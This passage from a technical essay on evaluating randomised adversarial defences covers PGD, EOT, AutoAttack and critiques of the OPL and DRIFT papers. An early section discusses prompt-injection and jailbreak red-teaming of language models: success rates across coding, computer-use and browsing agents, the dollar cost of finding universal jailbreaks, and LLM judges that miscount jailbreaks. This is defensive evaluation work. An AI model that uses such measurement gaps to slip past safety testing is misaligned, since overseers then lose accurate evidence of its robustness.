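| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 |

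Almost the same share of attempts succeeded in coding and computer use, but the attacker broke a third of the coding scenarios and only one of the computer-use scenarios. All of the roughly 15 successful computer-use attempts were on that one scenario. The two rows of the invented example differ in the same way, although with so few scenarios the contrast here could partly be luck.

A broken scenario proves a weakness, because the model followed the planted instruction at least once. An unbroken one is less conclusive, because a scenario in which 1% of attempts succeed still has a 13% chance of going unbroken through all 200. Moreover, the attacker in the coding test had practised on earlier models, so this was another transfer attack. Anthropic still thinks the tests favour the attacker, because real attackers rarely know the target deployment and are easier to detect when they make repeated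 attempts.

Results for one setting don't carry over to another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attack attempts in a coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200.

Readers also can't safely compare different developers' figures. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963, which looks like a failure rate of 3.7%, the same as Opus 5's rate in web browsing. But OpenAI's score is for known attacks in one setting, while Anthropic's figure is the share of attempts by professional attackers that succeeded in another.

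Outside testing avoids some of these differences. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan's own results for 15 attacks per model range from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI reports the cost of searching for a jailbreak instead of a success rate. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI puts the cost above $14,200. Reporting the cost shows how hard the testers tried, which a success rate of 0% does not. But the $14,200 lower bound applies only to this search method, and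 a better one might find a jailbreak for less.

### When the judge is wrong

An image classifier's answer either matches the correct label or it doesn't. Whether a long answer to a harmful request counts as a jailbreak is a matter of judgement, and evaluators often leave it to another language model. Suppose that a share *a* of attacks truly succeed, and that the judge recognises a share *t* of the successes but also wrongly flags a share *f* of the failures. The reported success rate is then, on average,

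$$t\,a + f\,(1-a).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks actually succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. The judge has *t* = 90% and *f* = 30% on the first system, but *t* = 76% and *f* = 16% on the second, so the reported success rates are 60% and 46%. The two systems are equally safe, and the 14-point difference arises only because the judge makes different mistakes on them.

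A judge's false alarms add up over repeated attempts, just as a noisy classifier's chance errors add up over repeated checks. If no attack works but the judge wrongly flags 1% of responses at random, about 63% of prompts will appear to succeed within 100 attempts. Nasr and colleagues checked their attacks by hand to make sure they weren't exploiting the scoring. That removes false alarms, but to find out whether a low success rate is an underestimate, an evaluator also has to read some of the responses that the judge marked as failures.

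SmoothLLM is especially prone to these errors because its vote depends on a judge. If the evaluator uses the same judge to score the defence, a harmful response that the judge misses counts as safe in both the vote and the results. Judges can also mistake harmless replies for jailbreaks. When the defence changed too many characters, the models often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and several common judges classify that reply as a jailbreak.

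Prompt injections are easier to score if the attacker wants a specific action. In Anthropic's browser test, a program checks whether the injection succeeded.

### No agreed budget and few certificates

Changing each pixel by at most 8/255 leaves a panda in an image recognisable, so people still agree on the correct label. Limiting the number of changed characters doesn't ensure this for text, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewording can preserve it. A jailbreaker seeking a harmful answer also doesn't need to stay close to any original prompt, so every prompt the model accepts is an allowed input.

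This also removes one of the warning signs for image classifiers, which is that an attack fails even with no limit on how much it can change the input. A language model might in principle refuse a harmful request in every possible wording, so an unlimited attack could fail either because the model is safe or because the search was poor.

A certificate could establish whether a defence is robust, but only for a defined set of prompts, and most evaluations of language models don't define one. Robey and colleagues mention one 2023 method that applies a safety filter to substrings of the prompt. It needs more computation for longer prompts, and they consider it impractical against most jailbreaks.

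## What should an evaluation of a noisy defence report?

An evaluator can avoid most of the errors described so far by testing a noisy image classifier in the right order. Averaging over more draws of the noise does not help if each gradient is wrong, and nobody can interpret a score without knowing what it measures. The procedure below starts with the claim being tested, then covers the attack and the scoring. Most of its steps come from Carlini and colleagues, who warn against following any checklist mechanically.

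### The claim and the comparison

Evaluators of a random defence need to state the threat model first, including what the attacker knows about the noise and how many attempts the attacker gets. They also need to state whether the score is for one fresh draw of the noise, a vote over several draws, many submissions, or noise the attacker knows, because the same defence can score very differently on each.

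If the defence depends on hiding the noise, its designers should explain why an attacker can't learn it. Carlini and colleagues say such a secret must be easy to replace if it leaks, and must not be extractable by an attacker who queries the system. Fresh noise for every input meets both conditions, but a single random vector that the defence always adds to the network's output fails the second, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

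The second step is to test the same model without noise, using the same pictures, budget and attack. Ideally there are two controls, one trained without noise and one trained with noise that the evaluator switches off at test time. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of control for a module that rescales a network's internal signals. These are its results for an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255.

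| Network | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the module | 47.51% | 44.28% |
| Trained with the module, then switched off | 48.87% | 46.72% |
| Trained with the module, left on | 57.01% | 47.28% |

The module seemed to add 9.5 points under PGD but added only 3.0 under AutoAttack. The middle row shows that switching the module off lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.6 points, so most of the 3.0-point gain came from the training. The module's formula includes random draws, so if they stay on at test time, the attack also needs EOT.

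Noise present only during training is easier to evaluate. *Faults That Fortify* (Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on a graphics card at reduced voltage, which causes small random errors in its arithmetic. The controls were trained at normal voltage with the same random seeds, starting weights and settings, so voltage was the only systematic difference. The finished networks run at normal voltage and are deterministic, so an attacker doesn't need EOT. But the only attack was PGD, which may have missed adversarial examples for reasons unrelated to noise.

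Designers should also publish their code and trained weights, with a simple command that runs the complete defence on one picture. According to Carlini and colleagues, the researchers who attacked the defences from the 2018 conference spent five times as long rebuilding them as evaluating them.

### Fixed noise first

The evaluator next sets the noise to one known draw and attacks the resulting deterministic model. Carlini and colleagues advise that if the attack still fails, it is probably faulty and needs correcting before the noise is added back. The attack may fail on some pictures because the model is robust on them, so the evaluator should also raise the budget and check that accuracy falls to zero.

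Fixed noise makes it easy to check the gradients too. Let *g* be the gradient that the attack computes at picture *x* under draw *r*, and let *u* be the direction of *g*, scaled to length 1. Moving a short distance *h* each way along *u* should change the loss at a rate equal to the length of *g*:

$$\frac{L(x + hu,\, r) - L(x - hu,\, r)}{2h} \approx \lVert g \rVert.$$

Both losses must use the same noise draw, or the noise will hide the difference between them. The check would still pass code that wrongly returned zero for half the pixels, because *u* would not involve those pixels. The evaluator should therefore repeat the check in random directions and compare each mismatch with the slope in that direction.

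Inaccurate gradients can reverse a conclusion even when a defence adds no noise. Lee and Kim tested SODEF, a defence that passes a network's features through a differential equation. The underlying classifier scored 53.69% by itself. With SODEF, it scored 57.76% when the attack used the adjoint method and 49.28% when it used full gradients, so a defence that had seemed to raise the score by about 4 points in fact lowered it by about 4. For diffusion purifiers that need too much memory for full gradients, Lee and Kim recommend their surrogate process over the adjoint method.

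Carlini and colleagues suggest restoring the noise gradually once the attack works, for example by letting the defence choose from longer and longer lists of known noise draws. For each list, the evaluator can run one attack that averages over the whole list and another that samples a few draws from it at each step. If the second attack does worse, its gradient estimates are too noisy, and the difference between the two results shows how much search failure this causes.

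### More effort and different attacks

If the defence draws fresh noise, the evaluator increases the number of steps, tries several step sizes and averages more draws per step until accuracy stops falling. Carlini and colleagues say that, with a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 1/255, white-box attacks on ordinary models usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though a few defences have needed a million. They recommend doubling the number of steps to test for convergence, and note that hardly any realistic attacker could compute 100 steps but not 1,000.

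Trying 1, 10 and 100 draws is more informative than doubling the number once. The settings also interact, since many small steps can substitute for averaging over draws, so the evaluator should vary them together and publish all the results.

The evaluation should also run the attack from several random starting points and with more than one loss. An untargeted attack usually lowers the score of the correct label, while a targeted attack raises the score of one particular wrong label. Targeting each wrong label in turn sometimes works better than an untargeted attack, although the untargeted attack should in theory be easier.

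An evaluation should next report transfer attacks, which search for adversarial pictures on a substitute model, where the defence's noise can't disturb the search. The noise-free control is the obvious substitute. Carlini and colleagues also suggest using an adversarially trained network or searching for pictures that fool several substitutes at once. They recommend at least one gradient-free attack and one that reads only labels, but the failure of either on a noisy model is weak evidence of robustness.

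The evaluator should then combine the attacks picture by picture, counting a picture as broken if any attack breaks it. This avoids a common confusion, where one defence looks better against one attack and a second defence looks better against another. If the classifier is random, the evaluator should collect the candidates from every attack for each picture, use many draws of the noise to choose the most damaging one, and then score only that candidate on fresh noise, so that chance errors don't count as successful attacks.

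If the defence has a certificate, the evaluation should report certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack, using the same budget and distance measure for both. The certificate covers only the pictures for which someone has computed it. The same table should include accuracy without an attack, since noise can make a model seem robust by making it wrong before any attack.

### Why AutoAttack is only a start

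Many papers on random defences rely on AutoAttack's version for random models. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) describes both this version and the standard one. The standard version runs four attacks: two automatic forms of PGD, Square Attack, and FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The random version runs only two forms of automatic PGD, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss based on differences between logits. By default, it averages 20 draws per step, so it includes EOT, but it has no gradient-free attack.

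Noise can also disrupt how automatic PGD sets its step size. The attack starts with steps of twice the budget and halves them at set checkpoints if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss. If the noise in the loss is larger than the change from one step, about half of the steps will seem to raise it, so the step size halves at every checkpoint. In a run of 100 steps at 8/255, the first 41 steps would be eight levels or larger, enough to move a pixel from its original value to the limit at once. Only the last 30 would be one level or smaller. After each halving, the attack also restarts from the picture with the highest loss so far, which may just have had a lucky noise draw.

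Lee and Kim found that a purifier called ADP had 59.5% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 33.5% under PGD with EOT, so this kind of evaluation can miss a 26-point drop in accuracy. AutoAttack is still worth running because it is easy to reproduce. But its designers couldn't know which operations in a new defence need a substitute gradient, which loss works best, or how many draws of the noise are needed. Whoever designs an adaptive attack has to work these out for each defence.

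### How precise is the score?

Suppose that 46% of 512 test pictures survive an attack. If *A* is the measured accuracy and *n* the number of pictures, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.46 \times 0.54}{512}} \approx 2.2 \text{ points}.$$

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 4.3 points, each way, from 41.7% to 50.3%. The margin would be ±12 points with 64 pictures and about ±1 point with 10,000.

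The ±4.3-point interval includes the randomness of the noise if the evaluator scores each picture once, with an independent noise draw for each. If all the pictures share one draw, that draw can raise or lower the whole score, and the interval does not include this extra variation.

An evaluation should say what kind of variation its error figure covers, because published figures differ. Lee and Kim give DiffPure's accuracy as 46.84 ± 1.44%, where 1.44 is the standard deviation over five runs on the same 512 pictures. That figure reflects the noise and the attack's random choices, but not whether the 512 pictures happened to be unusually easy. In other papers, the ± refers to variation between separately trained models.

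Comparing two models on the same pictures is more precise than their separate intervals imply, because pictures that both models get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Suppose 40 of the 512 pictures are classified correctly under attack only with noise, and 20 only without it. The noisy model leads by 20 pictures, or 3.9 percentage points, with an interval of about ±2.9. Treating the scores as independent would give an interval of about ±6.1, which is too wide to detect the difference. Evaluators should therefore publish the result for each picture as well as the totals.

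Large test sets can take too much computing. To measure an accuracy of 46% to within ±1 point, an evaluator needs about 9,500 pictures. The long attack on DiffPure called the diffusion model 400,000 times per picture, so running it on 9,500 pictures would take 3.8 billion calls. A small test set is a reasonable compromise for such a defence, but a two-point lead on 512 pictures is weak evidence that one defence is better than another.

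### What different results mean

The table assumes that the models, pictures, budget and scoring rule stay the same, and that the differences are larger than the sampling error.

| Result | What follows |
|---|---|
| The noisy model's lead disappears as the attack averages more draws | The lead came from search failure |
| Accuracy stays level when steps and draws increase tenfold | This is consistent with robustness, but a different kind of attack may still lower the score |
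| The attack fails even with known, fixed noise | The gradients or the search are probably faulty, unless accuracy falls to zero at larger budgets |
| The attack works with fixed noise but often fails with hidden noise | Hiding the noise helps, the search is failing, or both |
| The model scores the same with and without noise | The noise adds little to the score, which may still be too high for other reasons |
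| Transferred pictures cause more errors than the direct attack | The direct attack missed adversarial examples |
| Square Attack causes fewer errors than PGD | This is the expected order, and on a noisy model it says little about masking |
| Accuracy collapses only when one error in many checks counts | Chance errors may explain the fall, so the final pictures need scoring on fresh noise |
| More of the initially correct pictures survive, but accuracy over all pictures does not rise | The noise causes errors before the attack does |
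| The noisy model's certified accuracy is higher than the plain model's accuracy under attack | The noisy model is more robust, even if the attack was weak |

### Oscillatory predictive learning

These checks can be applied to a new claim in a September 2026 paper by Habibi and colleagues. Their defence, oscillatory predictive learning (OPL), uses a network whose units behave like coupled oscillators. Each unit starts in a random state, then adjusts to the picture and to its neighbours over several steps. The network first learns to predict one altered view of a picture from another, then trains as an ordinary classifier. Neither stage uses adversarial examples. The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

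| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 86.81% |
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| AutoAttack's random version, 20 draws per step | 76.63% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 5 draws per step, 5 restarts | 76.10% |
| Pictures transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

Habibi and colleagues' evaluation included many of the recommended checks. They used EOT, increased the number of PGD steps from 10 to 100, ran gradient-free and transfer attacks, trained several control networks and released their code. Accuracy under PGD fell from 79.80% at 10 steps to 76.10% at 100, and only 0.4 points of that drop came after 50 steps.

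But the transfer attack did more damage than either white-box attack. PGD lowered accuracy by 10.7 points and the transfer attack lowered it by 16.2, so PGD caused errors on at most about two-thirds of the vulnerable pictures that the network had first classified correctly. The transfer attack also did more damage than PGD with a straight-line budget of 0.5, where accuracy was 78.52% under the transfer attack and 82.11% under PGD. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger adaptive attack might lower the score further at 8/255.

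They take Square Attack's weaker result as a sign that the gradients are informative. Square Attack should be weaker if they are, but the random starting states also hinder it by making the output scores noisy. The transfer result is better evidence, and it suggests that the gradients are not informative.

Combining the attacks picture by picture would lower the score. Accuracy would be about 60% if PGD and the transfer attack broke entirely different pictures, and 70.6% if the transfer attack broke every picture that PGD did. The true figure is somewhere between, and Habibi and colleagues could calculate it from results they already have.

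The main AutoAttack test always used 20 draws per step and the PGD test always used five, so neither shows whether more draws would help the attack. The evaluation also didn't include an attack on the published network with known, fixed starting states, or a plot of the network's accuracy against the budget.

One of their controls suggests that too few draws may not be the main problem. A version they trained without random starting states scored 76.81% on the same evaluation, almost the same as the random version. The comparison is imperfect because the version without randomness was a separate network with slightly different training settings, but randomness seems to contribute little to the score. If the white-box attack is performing poorly, the cause could be the repeated oscillator updates, which might produce poor gradients even without noise.

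A good way to look for the cause would be to run all four attacks of standard AutoAttack on the deterministic version, where no noise would interfere with Square Attack. Pictures that fool this version would also be good candidates for a transfer attack on the random version. An ordinary ResNet-50 is a rather distant substitute for the random version, so a closer one might lower accuracy by more than the 16.2 points already found.

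Two other results are hard to interpret. The same attack reduced the accuracy of a random version with four-dimensional oscillators to 0.62%, compared with about 76% for two-dimensional ones. This shows that the attack code can defeat a very similar network, but the difference could mean either that two-dimensional oscillators are much more robust or that they produce worse gradients. In the paper's list of additional runs, two with the same listed settings scored 75.85% and 30.13%. Either some unlisted setting differed, or training sometimes produces a much weaker network. The main result's standard deviation over five trained networks is only 0.76 points, which does not reflect variation this large.

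Habibi and colleagues compare OPL's 76.63% with DiffPure's original 71.29% and claim a lead of 5.3 points. They cite Lee and Kim as recommending AutoAttack's random version, but Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT, and had used it to lower DiffPure's score to about 51%. Using that lower score would make OPL's lead look larger, but the comparison would be fair only if OPL had faced an attack as well suited to its design. Habibi and colleagues also list two adversarially trained networks that scored 73.71% and 75.28% under standard AutoAttack. OPL outscores both at 76.63% but neither at 70.59%.

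The evidence therefore supports an upper limit of about 70.6% on this network's robust accuracy at 8/255. It does not rule out some robustness, but nobody has yet measured how far a well-adapted attack would lower the score.

### DRIFT's diagnostics

The 2025 paper on *DRIFT* includes a test missing for OPL, which is to vary the number of draws. DRIFT puts one of four small trained filters, chosen at random, in front of an existing classifier. Training makes the gradients through different filters point in different directions, so that an image made to attack one filter is less likely to work on the others. For a transformer network at a budget of 4/255, the main results give 56.74% accuracy under PGD with EOT, using five draws per step. In the appendix, accuracy is 57.62% with five draws but 38.57% with 20, and the main results should have featured the 20-draw figure.

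With only four filters, an attacker could compute the gradient through each one and average the four. If each filter is equally likely, this gives the exact average and takes one fewer gradient computation per step than five random draws. Five draws leave out at least one filter on 77% of steps, and 20 draws do so on about 1%.

The designers also attacked each filter separately and tested the resulting pictures on the other three. Accuracy on the transformer stayed between 71% and 77%, which they took as evidence that attacks don't transfer between filters. But the table omits each filter's accuracy against its own attack, which is the fixed-noise result. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the pictures failed to transfer or the attack was too weak to fool any filter.

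Two further diagnostics were meant to rule out masked gradients. The first plots the loss around a picture, averaged over 128 draws at each of 1,681 points, and shows a smooth, nearly flat surface. Averaging so many draws removes the variation that an attack with five draws faces. The plot also extends only 3/255, or about 0.012, along two random directions of length 1, whereas the attacker's budget of 4/255 allows changes of length 6.1, about 500 times as far. A smooth surface so close to the picture is weak evidence about the region the attacker can search.

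The second diagnostic compares computed gradients with measured slopes in random directions. The median mismatch was between 0.005 and 0.008, depending on the step size, which the designers considered small. But the median gradient had a length of 1.67 across 150,528 pixel values, so the typical slope in a random direction was 1.67/√150,528, or about 0.004. The mismatch was therefore at least as large as the slope, and a gradient of all zeros would have produced a similar mismatch. Replacing the filters with the identity function in the backward pass, even though they are differentiable, may have caused some of the mismatch.

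The test set may also have been small. *DRIFT* lists nine accuracies for its ResNet without an attack or under attacks that ignore the filters, and six of them match multiples of 1/189 rounded to two decimal places. For example, 84.66% is 160 out of 189 and 76.19% is 144 out of 189. If those tests used 189 pictures, the 95% interval around 76.19% is about ±6 points. Sampling error of that size is too small to explain the 19-point fall between five and 20 draws, particularly since the attacks were on the same model.
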